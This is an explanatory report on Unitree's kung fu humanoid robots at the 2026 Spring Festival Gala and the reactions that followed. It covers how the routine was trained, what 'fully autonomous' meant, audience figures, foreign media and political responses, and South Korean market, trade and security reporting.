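# Foreign reactions to Unitree's 2026 gala robots and the security concerns that followed

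## What Unitree's robots did at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala

On the evening of 16 February 2026, Lunar New Year's Eve, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed kung fu beside children on the Spring Festival Gala, the annual variety show on China's state broadcaster. Clips of the routine spread worldwide. Foreign media were both impressed and uneasy, and in March a witness cited the routine at a US congressional hearing on security risks.

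The unease covers several concerns that people often conflate, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Robots with cameras, microphones and a network connection can send telemetry (data about their own state and surroundings) to remote servers. They can also have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider read their data, disrupt them or control them. Robots are also dual-use, since an army can buy the same machine as a factory. A country that buys most of its robots from China may come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

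Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in the eastern city of Hangzhou in 2016. The company started with quadruped robots, which most people call robot dogs, and later added humanoid robots. Both are forms of embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, lists these two as the core products, alongside a line of components such as joint modules, dexterous hands and sensors. Unitree listed in Shanghai in August 2026 at a price that valued the company at about 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

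Two Unitree humanoid models, the G1 and the H2, appeared at the gala. The G1 is about 1.27 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. TechRadar's *Bigger than the Super Bowl* (2026) lists its price in China as about 85,000 yuan ($12,300). The H2 is roughly the size of an adult.

The gala, called Chunwan in Chinese, dates from 1983 and typically runs for four hours. The Standard's *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime*, a Reuters report, compares its cultural place in China to that of the Super Bowl in the United States. Three other robot makers, Galbot, Noetix and MagicLab, also had slots. Georg Stieler, a technology consultant, told Reuters that companies that appear at the gala gain government orders, investor attention and market access. Caixin Global's *At China's Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026) reports that the exposure cost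 each company more than 100 million yuan ($14.5 million). Unitree's kung fu act was partly an advertisement, and much of what is known about it comes from Unitree.

### The routine

The act was called *WuBOT*, after *wu*, the Chinese word for "martial". Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) relays the broadcaster's interviews with the act's creators. More than twenty robots shared the stage with pupils of the Tagou Martial Arts School in Henan province. The robots ran between formations, vaulted over tables, sparred with staffs, and swung swords and nunchucks, all close to the children.

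One part of the act imitated drunken boxing, a kung fu style whose fighters stagger and fall as if drunk. In a mock duel, a robot collapsed and sprang back up. The director, Chi Yuhan, said the team had written the fall into the script after watching footage of a robot toppling in rehearsal. An H2 closed the act with a sword routine and a fist-and-palm salute beside one of the young martial artists. At a second venue in Yiwu, an H2 in the Monkey King's armour rode on quadruped robots that represented his cloud.

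Unitree claims a series of "world firsts" for the evening. The list comes from Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), a press release of the following day:

- continuous freestyle parkour over tables
- a launched aerial flip with a maximum height above 3 metres
- continuous flips on a single leg
- a backflip after two steps up a wall
- an Airflare (a breakdancing move in which the body circles over the hands) of seven and a half rotations
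- movement of the whole group between positions at up to 4 metres per second

Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) attributed these claims to the company. CGTN (2026), the international arm of the group that produces the gala, repeated most of them as fact. The categories are narrow, so being first in them is weak evidence of a lead over other robot makers. For the 3-metre flip, the robots took off from custom-built launchers rather than relying on their own legs to reach that height. Wang compared the launchers to the devices that people use for extreme stunts.

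TechNode's *Unitree Robotics humanoid robots steal the show* (2025) described the previous year's act, in which H1 robots, an older model, wore floral vests, performed the folk dance yangge with human dancers and spun red handkerchiefs. Reuters counted sixteen robots. They changed formation at a slow walk, whereas the 2026 robots ran. The improvement is plain from the footage, but it did not come from a year's progress in software alone. The 2025 dancers were full-size H1s, while the 2026 act relied heavily on the G1, a shorter and lighter machine that is easier to throw into a flip. Launchers, new hands and stronger motors also account for part of the difference.

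### How Unitree made it

Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) summarises Unitree's published technical account of the act, which explains the method but gives no failure rates.

Preparation began in November 2025. The engineers first pretrained a motion model on data from a wide range of stunts, then fine-tuned it on the moves in the routine. Much of this training took place in simulation, where falls couldn't damage the robots. Wang told the broadcaster that the launched flip took hundreds of millions of simulated attempts before the team adjusted it on real robots. In March 2026, a Beijing research institute announced a system that also uses two stages of training to learn backflips and martial arts kicks, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026).

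Weapons made the problem harder, because a swinging staff pulls on the hand that holds it. A Unitree technician explained the solution in *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活*, an article in the Chinese edition of the *Global Times* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026). The engineers modelled the physics of the weapons in the simulation, then trained the robots in it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and receives a higher score for the ones that work. The robots learned to sense how the weapon was moving and adjust the torque in their joints to match.

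Each robot also had to track its position. Ordinary positioning software tends to drift or lose track during a flip, and small errors add up over a long routine until robots land in the wrong place. The robots carried 3D lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. An algorithm combined the lidar readings with data from the robot's body to update its estimated position hundreds of times per second. A second pretrained model, for high-speed movement, then steered the robot to its target position and kept its gait looking human.

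Unitree also gave the robots sturdier limbs and fitted their main joints with motors that produce more power for the same size or weight. New hands let the robots grip props firmly and switch between them quickly.

A "cluster control platform" handled everything from planning the choreography to coordinating the robots live. Unitree says the robots were synchronised with one another at the level of milliseconds. Unitree's Lian Yingying gave a figure of a tenth of a second for their timing against the music and the human performers.

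### What "fully autonomous" means here

Unitree calls the act the world's first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoid robots. The company uses the phrase much more narrowly than most readers would, because the robots do not decide for themselves what to do. Citing a company statement, Tao (2026) reports in *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo* that a central control station sends out the trajectories and the sequence of movements. Each robot carries them out, scans the stage to locate itself and monitors its own state. If it strays, it can recover and rejoin the formation.

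A week after the gala, Unitree released a video of 49 G1 robots performing in unison at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing, using the same control platform. Staff told Tao that these robots followed pre-programmed instructions, without remote manual control, and could rebalance themselves after a bad landing.

"Autonomous" here means that nobody steered the robots by hand during the act and that each robot corrected its own errors. The self-correction is a real achievement, since a robot that only replayed recorded joint angles would fall at the first slip. But people chose the moves and their order, so the robots did not decide what to do next.

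Unitree has not said how often its robots failed in rehearsal, how large an error they could recover from, or whether staff stood ready to take over during the broadcast. Geopolitechs said stage shows of this kind could involve remote control, but offered no evidence that Unitree used it.

Galbot made a stronger claim for its robot, which folded clothes and picked up broken glass. Its founder, Wang He, told Chen and colleagues that the robot did this by making decisions in real time, with no preset program. This is also a company's claim, and the robot appeared in a short film, which allows retakes.

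### How many people watched

Press reports put the gala's audience at between about 400 million and more than a billion. The 2026 figures come from the broadcaster, China Media Group, and measure different things.

CGTN (2026) reported that an average of 325 million people were watching or listening in any given minute, with a peak above 400 million. The Diplomatic Society's *A Stunning Showcase at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) gives a preliminary cumulative live audience of 677 million across all channels up to midnight. In a cumulative count, someone who tuned in briefly for the robots counts the same as someone who stayed all evening.

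The figure of "over a billion" viewers comes from earlier galas. Dao Insights' *1.14 Billion Watch Chinese New Year Gala Live* (2021) breaks the preliminary 2021 total of 1.14 billion into 571 million people on television and 569 million online, which probably double-counts anyone who used both. Within days the broadcaster had a higher figure of 1.27 billion viewers worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Chinese broadcaster's Spring Festival Gala reaches global audiences* (2021). The Space Review's *Gala time! The Chinese New Year narratives of the space program* (2026) connects the billion with a Guinness World Records recognition in 2018 and describes those viewers as simultaneous. That is hard to reconcile with a peak of some 400 million in 2026, a year that CGTN presented as record-breaking.

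The broadcaster counted 13.5 billion views, not individual viewers, by midnight, including clicks on replays, according to Thairath's *China Media Group's 2026 Chinese New Year Gala Spectacular* (2026). By eight the next morning, its domestic total across all media was 23 billion, up 37 per cent from 2025. TechRadar compared the 23 billion with the 137.8 million live viewers of that year's Super Bowl. A fairer comparison would use the gala's average or peak live audience, which is still two to three times the American figure. None of these figures measures the audience for the kung fu act alone or the number of people abroad who saw only a clip of it.

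### A controlled stage

Wang defends the acrobatics by arguing that a robot must stand and move reliably before it can do useful work. Unitree proposes using the group-control system for inspection and warehouse sorting, and CGTN presented the table vaults as relevant to placing goods on shelves. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the electronics and information industry, partly agrees with Wang. He told Chen and colleagues that the routine amounted to a demanding road test for industrial, emergency and public-safety uses.

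The stage, however, removes most of what makes such work difficult. Geopolitechs notes that it has a perfectly flat floor with good grip, steady humidity, no weather, and preset lighting. Hong Liu, a researcher at Fudan University, credits the robots with a leap in engineering maturity in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (2026). But Liu sees a remaining gap before they can cope with open environments, because the stage is a controlled one. Zhong said the robots still lack the ability to take a spoken instruction in an unfamiliar home or shopping centre and break it into steps on the spot, without a pre-arranged sequence.

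Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied AI centre at a research institute in Shenzhen, said a controllable environment and repeated tuning can raise a performing robot's success rate. A working robot has to meet demands on cost, stability, efficiency and safety at the same time, and do so for long enough to be worth having. He expects the decisive progress to come from hands that reliably combine touch, force control and planning, because most of the value in human work comes from handling things. The kung fu routine showed that a robot could judge an obstacle and land after jumping over a table, but it did not test whether a hand could pick up an unfamiliar object, which stocking shelves also requires.

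## How foreign media and politicians reacted

Most foreign journalists who covered the kung fu routine described the robots with admiration, and much of the alarm came from headline writers and social media users. Commentators who looked for a larger meaning usually wrote about Chinese industry, though one Arabic outlet wrote about war.

### Alarming headlines, admiring articles

"Creepily impressive", a phrase from a Live Science headline, is a fair summary of the mixed response, although the article itself describes nothing creepy. The subheading calls the demonstration "dazzling", and the site's technology editor describes the software, sensors and motors with approval. The only harsh words are for the 2025 robots, which looked "stiff and clumsy". The article quotes no critics and does not mention security.

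International Business Times Australia's *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* attributes the same two words to viewers, without naming any viewers. The article describes the New Year festivities as still under way, so it probably appeared within days of the gala, but it is unclear whether it came before or after Live Science's piece. The phrase is also missing from the social media posts collected by the Daily Dot, a US site that covers internet culture. Perhaps an editor at one outlet wrote the phrase and the other attributed it to viewers, or perhaps somebody posted it first and both outlets picked it up.

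BGR's *China's Robot Demonstration Feels Like Something From A Sci-Fi Nightmare* matches its headline more closely. The US technology site calls the show impressive but points out that a single mistake could injure someone. It also questions how robots that only perform programmed motions would respond to an accident on stage. That question is reasonable, given that the machines were swinging staffs near children, and Unitree has not answered it. But it concerns physical safety, which is separate from hacking, military use or dependence on Chinese suppliers.

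The headline and text differ most in Oddity Central's *Real-Life Terminators*. The article says Unitree is proving wrong those who thought humanoid robots were far from managing difficult movements.

### Fear, awe and laundry

The X posts collected by the Daily Dot were more varied than its description of stunned viewers suggests. One user warned that the "arrival of the Terminator is closer than you think". Another was amazed that robots that could barely wave a handkerchief a year earlier were now doing backflips with nunchucks. A third thought it was ridiculous to spend billions of dollars on dancing robots. A fourth asked why a country with so many people needed robots at all, and whether any work would be left. None of these posts mentioned cameras, data or hacking.

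The Daily Dot reported that sceptics questioned Unitree's claim of full autonomy. The user who mentioned the Terminator felt the need to add that the footage was "not AI".

In Australia, The Nightly's *Chinese New Year Robot Kungfu Gala* reported that the dance left viewers "both impressed and terrified". It quoted one user who wrote "our end is near and people call this beautiful" and another who complained that the robots had mastered kung fu but still couldn't fold laundry properly.

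The housework jokes are better technical criticism than the Terminator posts because the routine did not test how well the robots handle unfamiliar objects. The US site Futurism made the same argument seriously in *Kung Fu Bot*. It called the sparring "unquestionably impressive" but well rehearsed, and expected household chores to be much harder. It also doubted that nunchucks would give China any advantage on the battlefield.

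A later accident supports some of this caution. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X, a humanoid intended for security and emergency rescue, failed a side flip and lost part of a leg during a live kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The H2-X is a different model from those at the gala, and one fall doesn't establish a failure rate, but the accident does show that a flawless broadcast is weak evidence of reliability.

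### The show as an industrial signal

Reuters opened its report on the gala with China's "cutting-edge industrial policy" and the country's push to dominate humanoid robots. Outlets that carried the report presented it differently. The Malay Mail (2026) placed a summary about national pride and global market dominance above it, while DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, filed it under "Lifestyle". Editors who had added no reporting therefore partly shaped readers' first impressions.

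European outlets also covered more than the acrobatics. *Kung Fu and Dance*, in the Slovak outlet Statement, called the performances "more than spectacular theater" and cited analysts who thought the software could soon be used in factories. The article's photograph shows a robot from EngineAI, which was not one of the four robot makers at the gala. In *China ushers in the Year of the Horse — with AI robots*, for the German broadcaster DW, Aftab (2026) asked what people in China thought of a future steered by their government.

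Marina Zhang, who studies Australia's relations with China at the University of Technology Sydney, made the fullest case for seeing the show as a statement about Chinese industry. In The Conversation on 25 February, Zhang (2026) called it a "prime-time industrial signal". She noted that it came shortly before the annual political meetings at which China was expected to approve its next five-year plan. She also thought the number of companies on stage mattered more than the choreography, because it reflected competition among more than 150 Chinese makers of humanoid robots.

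Zhang then wrote that Australia needed clearer rules on who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. She suggested screening suppliers for cyber risk and data practices before their robots enter hospitals, ports or aged care. She also wanted Australia to rely less on imported parts. Unlike most popular coverage, her article treated safety, data security and dependence on imports as separate problems, each with its own remedy.

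In The Diplomat on 13 March, Zhang (2026) pointed out that the Chinese premier's annual work report had named embodied intelligence as a distinct category for the first time, and that on 3 March the authorities had released the country's first national system of standards for humanoid robots. Shared standards let companies use compatible parts and common tests, which lowers costs. Zhang compared the robots to China's early electric vehicles, which foreign competitors underestimated until the factories and supply chains were in place.

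These policy documents support her argument better than the performance does, and she conceded that the gala did not prove that humanoids were ready for general use. She also acknowledged that Chinese firms still depend on Japanese and European machine tools to make precise components, and on software from the US chipmaker Nvidia. The comparison with electric vehicles is weaker, because electric cars replaced a product that people already bought in huge numbers, while humanoid robots do not yet have an everyday use with comparable demand.

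### The show as a military signal

Two days after the gala, the Arabic-language site Noon Post (2026) ran an article whose headline translates as "Robot soldiers: how far has China come in militarising robots?" It described the routine as entertainment on the surface and a "coded telegram" to the world's capitals underneath. The article moved from the swords and staffs on stage to armed quadruped robots in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia and "robot wolves" at a military parade in September 2025. It then described a hypothetical invasion of Taiwan in which humanoid robots would land first and draw the defenders' fire.

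The Noon Post article shows that China's armed forces are interested in robots, but it does not show that the stage robots could fight. They performed a sword routine choreographed by people on a flat floor, and did not have to choose targets, cross rough ground or face an opponent who was trying to win. The article also mentioned a robot that fell and got up unaided, but did not explain that the director had scripted the fall. One of the posts it embedded had a video of Unitree humanoids as soldiers, which the caption described as AI-generated.

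European media treated the military theme more mildly. The Week's *China and the rise of the humanoid robots*, a digest of press coverage, repeated Euronews's question of whether Europe should be concerned. It also included a prediction that military and security organisations would probably adopt robots shaped like humans and animals.

### Merz at Unitree

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Unitree's headquarters in Hangzhou on 26 February, ten days after the gala, at the end of his first official trip to China as chancellor. Such trips take time to arrange, so the broadcast probably did not prompt the visit. Dancing robots welcomed him, according to the Reuters report *Germany's Merz says challenges remain as he concludes inaugural China trip* (Rinke, 2026). A photograph shows him at a humanoid boxing display.

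In a series of captioned photographs, the German Federal Chancellery wrote that the robots "jump, dance and even fight" and that models already on the Chinese market could help with household chores. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is more cautious about household robots. Zhang wrote in The Conversation that Wang considers it hard to build one "brain" that works in every household and expects robots to be used earlier in fixed settings such as factories.

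Merz's own opinion of the robots is harder to establish. He took no on-the-record questions from journalists during the trip, according to DW's live coverage, *Merz in China* (Hallam, Vaid and Ford, 2026). The Hangzhou government's *Merz visit highlights opportunities* (2026) quotes him as impressed by "Unitree's progress in robotics", in a list that also included Mercedes-Benz's work on self-driving cars. ANKASAM's *What Merz's China tech vanguard visit reveals* quotes an Instagram clip he recorded at Unitree, in which he mentions China's "dynamics" and its "uprising mood", presumably a clumsy translation of *Aufbruchstimmung*, the optimism of a new start.

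He complained publicly about trade, telling reporters in Hangzhou that some Chinese production capacity far exceeded market demand and had become a problem for Europe. Germany's trade deficit with China had reached a record 89 billion euros ($105 billion) in 2025. Neither Reuters nor DW reported that he raised any security concern about robots.

The next day, back in Germany, Merz made the remark that commentators later tied to the robots. CGTN's *Merz says Germany must 'work harder,' cites China after official visit* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country is "simply no longer productive enough". Macau Post Daily's *Xi, Merz hit the reset button for amicably pragmatic Sino-German ties* (2026) places the speech at an election rally in the town of Volkmarsen and uses "capable" instead of "productive" in its translation. In its longer quotation, Merz says that coming back from China gives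 you an even clearer feeling that work-life balance and a four-day week cannot sustain prosperity. He refers to the trip as a whole, and neither outlet quotes him mentioning robots.

Merz had also been making this argument for months, so Hangzhou gave him at most a new example. LaPresse (2025) reported an almost identical line about the four-day week from a May 2025 speech. Asia Business Daily's *Controversy over Recent Remarks by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz* has another version from 14 January 2026, when he told a business audience in eastern Germany that the economy's overall productivity was "not high enough". DW's *CDU, Merz target 'lifestyle part-time' work in Germany* (2026) covered the dispute in Germany over these remarks almost three weeks before the gala.

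DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, nevertheless presented his visit to a ten-year-old start-up as a sign that manufacturing power was shifting. It contrasted German debates about shorter working hours with the Chinese practice of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

Jun Du, an economist at Aston University in Britain, agreed that Germany was in trouble but rejected Merz's solution, arguing in the Taipei Times (2026) that he had confused working hours with productivity. German output per hour is around three to four times China's. She attributed what Merz saw at Unitree to directed state investment and to dense supplier clusters that let engineers build and revise prototypes quickly. Kirsch and Mühlhahn (2026), in *What Germany can learn from "China Speed"*, likewise credited fast decisions and efficient infrastructure over long hours.

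Du's argument is stronger, since a robot's balance depends far more on accumulated engineering than on how long people work. But her figure does not show how Germany compares in robotics. It measures output per hour across the whole economy, including farms, shops and offices, and a country can lead on that measure while falling behind in one industry.

### Why human-like machines unsettle people

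The usual explanation for the "creepy" part of the response is the uncanny valley. In his 1970 essay *The Uncanny Valley*, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the machines become more human-like, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Affinity then drops sharply and people feel uneasy. Mori expected movement to make the drop deeper.

Experiments support the first idea better than the second. In *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016), Maya Mathur and David Reichling asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robots' faces and found that likeability dipped among those that looked nearly human. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis Fails to Confirm the Predicted Effect of Motion* (2014), Lukasz Piwek, Lawrie McKay and Frank Pollick tested movement with animated full-body characters. Better motion made the characters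 more acceptable, including the one people had liked least when it stood still.

Neither experiment involved anything like a robot vaulting a table with a sword. Mori discussed speed, but his example was a robot whose smile turned creepy when its face moved at half the intended pace. The gala robots also fit the theory awkwardly. The G1 moves like a human, but it has a dark visor instead of a face, and nobody would mistake it for a person. Ayse Saygin and colleagues, in *The Thing That Should Not Be* (2012), studied the reverse case, an android that looked human but moved mechanically. They found a distinctive brain response, which they attributed to the mismatch, but they did not test a mechanical body that moved like a human.

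A simpler explanation is that people saw something strong, fast and armed, and thought about what it could do to them. Beliefs about control also matter. In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed people a video of robots. Those who believed the robots could disregard human commands found them more threatening. Unitree's phrase "fully autonomous" may have encouraged that belief, although people had written the routine its robots followed.

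### What headlines and posts reveal about opinion

Headlines and collections of posts do not show how many people felt afraid, because editors choose headlines partly to attract readers and journalists look for vivid posts. A post in English on X does not show where its author lives, and a view count includes people who watched in delight, in horror or by accident. *When robots outshine humans, I have to ask*, a TNW opinion piece that recommended both admiration and caution, also exaggerated the number of viewers by putting the robots on "billions of screens", well above the broadcaster's preliminary count of the live audience.

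A very different audience saw the G1 in June 2026, when eight of the robots danced with a performer from Sichuan on the television show America's Got Talent. Chow (2026) reported in *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them* that the audience cheered while Congress was considering a ban on such robots. People attend a talent show to be entertained, so their applause, like jokes about the Terminator, is a poor measure of national opinion. It also doesn't conflict with the politicians' position, since someone can enjoy a robot's dancing and still object to its use in a hospital.

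A survey of a representative sample could separate these attitudes, but no pollster appears to have run one on foreign reactions to the gala. The closest substitutes are general surveys. In a Eurobarometer poll that the European Commission published in February 2025, a year before the routine, more than 60 per cent of Europeans took a positive view of robots and AI at work. The question was about workplaces, not humanoid robots from China.

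## South Korean reporting on China's robots and security

South Korea has more at stake in China's robots than most of the countries whose media covered the gala. Its manufacturers use 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, about four times the American density of 307, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in the blog post *U.S. Section 232 Robotics Investigation* (2026). The Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group competes with Unitree through its US subsidiary Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid and the Spot quadruped. South Korea is also an American ally, and by March some members of the US Congress were treating Unitree as a threat. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice for the 17 March hearing, *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics* (2026), lists a Boston Dynamics vice-president among the witnesses.

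Korean journalists had reason to write about leaked data, military use and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Much of what they published was about commercial competition, which overlaps with dependence. Korean robot makers losing customers to Unitree is a commercial problem, but it would become a national security problem if Korean factories could later get robots or parts only from China.

### The gala as a warning to industry

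The Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026), published the day after the show, was favorable and did not mention security. It noted that the robots moved much more naturally than in 2025, and relayed Wang Xingxing's view that humanoids exist to serve people, not to show off technology.

The Financial News, a Korean business daily, ran a much gloomier column on 25 February. In *Survival Strategy in the Nutcracker*, Lee (2026) began with the kung fu robots, wrongly calling them H1s. Lee saw them as a sign of how fast China adopts new technology, along with self-driving cars in Shanghai and a holiday boom in renting robots for banquets and promotions.

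The column's main evidence is a South Korean science ministry assessment of 50 strategic technologies. South Korea led China in 17 of them in 2022 but only six in 2024. On a scale that sets the United States at 100, China scored 91.3 and South Korea 82.7.

Lee used the image of a nutcracker to describe a trading nation caught between Chinese technology and an American ally that has changed its strategy. Lee described both as aimed at South Korea "like a dagger", but the column was about tariffs, supply chains and technical standards, not weapons or spying. Lee proposed turning the whole country into something like a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try new technology under relaxed rules.

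The ministry's figures support this argument better than the gala does, but most of the 50 technologies have little to do with robots. The Asia Business Daily's *Current Status of South Korea’s Robot Software Competitiveness* (2026) gives the same assessment's figures for advanced robotics and manufacturing, which put South Korea 2.3 years behind the United States and China 1.3 years behind. That implies China leads South Korea by about a year, which is less alarming than a score of six out of 50.

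### Where military and data concerns appear

Lee wrote three weeks before the US hearing and could not have cited it. The Korea Times' *China increases presence in Korea's advanced robot market*, from early March, mentions neither the hearing nor the gala, and neither do two articles on robot software that The Asia Business Daily published that month. All of these pieces are about industry. None combines data security, military use and economic dependence in one argument, and none mentions hacking or telemetry. The software articles discuss data only as something Korean companies have too little of to train their robots.

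At the end of March, the Korean outlet BusinessKorea covered an effort by two US senators, one from each party, to ban Chinese robots, according to the news aggregator Ground News (2026).

Other Korean articles covered China's army. In November 2025, three months before the gala, The Asia Business Daily reported that quadruped "wolf robots" had appeared in Chinese footage of exercises for a landing on Taiwan. They weigh about 70 kilograms, carry up to 20 kilograms of weapons, and are meant to charge enemy lines and blow themselves up. China North Industries Group, a state-owned arms maker, developed them, so they are not evidence about Unitree.

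In September, Seo (2026) reported in the Electronic Times that the Chinese army's official newspaper had called for moving the latest technology quickly from laboratories to training grounds and for raising robot "fighters". The call came just after a humanoid sports event in Beijing where robots ran, danced and boxed. Seo's headline, *어제까지 달리기하던 中 로봇, 전투복 입는다*, translates roughly as "Chinese robots that were running races until yesterday put on combat uniforms". Seo linked public performances to military use, as the Noon Post article on the gala did, but supported the link with a statement from the army's newspaper.

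### Chinese robots on the Korean market

Chinese companies hold more than 70 per cent of South Korea's service robot market and 54 per cent of its robot vacuum market, according to Korea Association of AI Robot Industry figures cited by The Korea Times. These are relatively simple machines, such as the robots that carry food to restaurant tables. The figures show that Chinese makers already have customers and distributors in the country, but not that Koreans are buying Chinese humanoids.

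On 30 January, two weeks before the gala, the discount chain Emart opened a robot store at its Yeongdeungpo branch in Seoul. It offered Unitree's G1 humanoid for 30 million won (about $20,500) and its Go2 quadruped for 3.99 million won. The G1 cost around two-thirds more than in China. By early March the store had drawn crowds, but Unitree's humanoids had barely sold. Most models had sold fewer than ten units, and customers had reportedly bought only one Go2. The Korea Times suggested that such interest could turn into purchases as people came to see robots as everyday products. That is possible, but many visitors to a new robot store may only want to look.

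Research laboratories and companies are more likely than shoppers to buy the robots. In May, *中 휴머노이드 기업 韓 접점 확대* (Kim, 2026) reported that Unitree was offering its cheaper humanoids for research, teaching and company trials, while its Shanghai-based rival AgiBot had begun a factory trial with a Korean partner. Kim described a growing fear that Chinese companies would use South Korea as a test bed and take over its young robot industry.

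In October, Wenqi Chen (2026) described a shift from dances and showrooms towards factories and cafes in *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI*. Ubtech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, had announced plans in July to test humanoids on a car-parts production line with two Korean companies, Duksan JM Robotics and AJIN Industrial. A Ubtech executive said several models were being tested at sites in South Korea, but did not specify them.

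The Beijing start-up Anyverse Dynamics had teamed up with the Korean coffee chain Hollys on robots that serve drinks and clear tables. The robots were still working in a Beijing cafe, and Anyverse planned to start trials in Korean cafes by the end of the year. The only Ubtech buyer named in the article was Galaxy Robot Park, an entertainment venue in Seoul, which paid around 170,000 yuan ($25,000) for a lifelike model called the U1.

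None of these trials came with figures for how many tasks the robots completed, how often they failed, or how their cost compared with that of a worker or a conventional robot arm. The trials show that Korean companies are willing to try Chinese humanoids, but not that they rely on them.

South Korea also appears to be an important market for Chinese exporters, though the sales are small in value. China exported 949 million yuan of "intelligent bionic robots", a category that covers humanoids and quadrupeds, in the first seven months of 2026, according to Chinese customs data. South Korea bought 96.45 million yuan of that, or about $14 million, making it the third-largest buyer after the United States and Japan. Ethan Qi, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Chen that Chinese suppliers had an opening because no Korean company yet offered humanoids at scale.

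Korean-owned companies sell quadruped robots but compete in niches. Seoul Shinmun's *中, 로봇개 물량 공세* (2026) reported in November that Chinese makers accounted for more than 90 per cent of shipments. Hyundai's Spot has been used to inspect steelworks, and Rainbow Robotics, a Samsung affiliate, competes on price and after-sales service.

### Duties on factory arms

In 2026, South Korea also imposed anti-dumping duties (charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices) on Chinese robots. The duties were unrelated to the gala and cover different machines from Unitree's.

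HD Hyundai Robotics, which belongs to a separate group from Hyundai Motor, had filed the original complaint. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* dates the start of the investigation to May 2025 and the first provisional duty to 21 November 2025, three months before the kung fu routine. The investigation and the duties applied to Japan as well as China.

The provisional anti-dumping duty covers "vertical articulated" industrial robots with four or more axes, which are jointed arms that weld or lift parts in a factory. Walking humanoids and quadrupeds do not fit this description. On 19 March, the finance ministry issued Announcement No. 2026-67, which extended the duty to 20 May. According to *South Korea extends the effective period of temporary anti-dumping duties* (2026), the duty exempted small high-speed robots, spraying robots, and collaborative robots (arms that work beside people)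 with a payload of up to 20 kilograms.

Punjab News Express' *S. Korea proposes anti-dumping tariffs on industrial robots from China, Japan* lists Kuka Robotics Guangdong, ABB Engineering Shanghai and Kawasaki Heavy Industries as the Chinese producers. It does not list Unitree. Kuka and ABB began as European companies, and Kawasaki is Japanese, so its inclusion among the Chinese producers may be a mistake.

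On 26 March, the Korea Trade Commission recommended final duties of 15.96 to 19.85 per cent on Chinese robots and 17.45 to 18.64 per cent on Japanese ones, according to MEXC's *South Korea has decided to impose tariffs on Japanese and Chinese robots* (2026). The finance ministry makes the decision, and the definitive duty took effect on 21 May. The final rates for Chinese robots were well below the provisional ones, which The Asia Business Daily gave as 21.17 to 43.60 per cent.

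The duties are therefore good evidence that Seoul will protect its makers of factory robot arms from cheap imports, but not that it regards Chinese robots as a security risk. An anti-dumping case depends on prices and harm to domestic producers, and this one treated Japan in much the same way as China.

### Joint projects

On the day of the commission's ruling, Korean and Chinese robot companies presented joint projects at a technology forum in Beijing. Caixin's *China, South Korea Robotics Firms Explore Embodied AI Cooperation* (2026) linked the event to warmer relations between the two countries under President Lee Jae-myung. Rovigos, a Korean logistics-robot company, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Chinese online retailer JD.com to design warehouse systems. It was also working with Unitree and hoped to work with Chinese partners to develop AI software that dispatches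 robots to jobs.

Such memoranda usually don't commit anyone to buy anything. The companies at the forum acknowledged difficulties with intellectual property, scarce parts and data that firms don't share. In a more concrete example, the Chinese company EncoSmart said it had delivered its first chicken-frying robot to Seoul in September 2025.

Not everyone in Korean industry opposes Chinese suppliers. Kim Jae-hwan, an executive director of the association that supplied the 70 per cent figure, told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that the two countries had very broad prospects for cooperation (*휴머노이드 로봇 10대 중 9대가 중국산...中 첨단 제조 수출의 새 '명함'*, 2026). Xinhua had an interest in quoting him, but his position makes sense for an association whose industry includes both potential users of Chinese robots and companies that compete with them.

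Memory chips give South Korea another reason to welcome Chinese robots. Global Times' *China's rapid progress in robotics offers South Korea opportunities* (2026) cited a Chosun Daily report, based on Counterpoint Research, forecasting that demand for the memory chips in humanoids' "brains" would grow more than twentyfold by 2030. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of such chips, could sell them to Unitree and its competitors. Global Times is a Chinese state-run paper arguing that Koreans should worry less, and the forecast starts from a very small number of robots. If the forecast is right, though, South Korea and China's robot makers would depend on each other, because the robots would need Korean chips.

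### Weak software

The Asia Business Daily's March series assumed that robot bodies are becoming similar and that software will determine who wins. Its first part, *China's Strategic Expansion of Investment in Robot Software*, described recent investments in two Shenzhen companies. LimX Dynamics had raised about 290.5 billion won from investors including JD.com, and X Square Robot had raised 209.3 billion won from Alibaba and a state-owned fund. Kim Ikjae, who directs AI and robotics research at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, said South Korea's individual technologies were among the world's best. He thought Korean companies had not combined them into complete systems or gathered enough data to turn them into a competitive industry.

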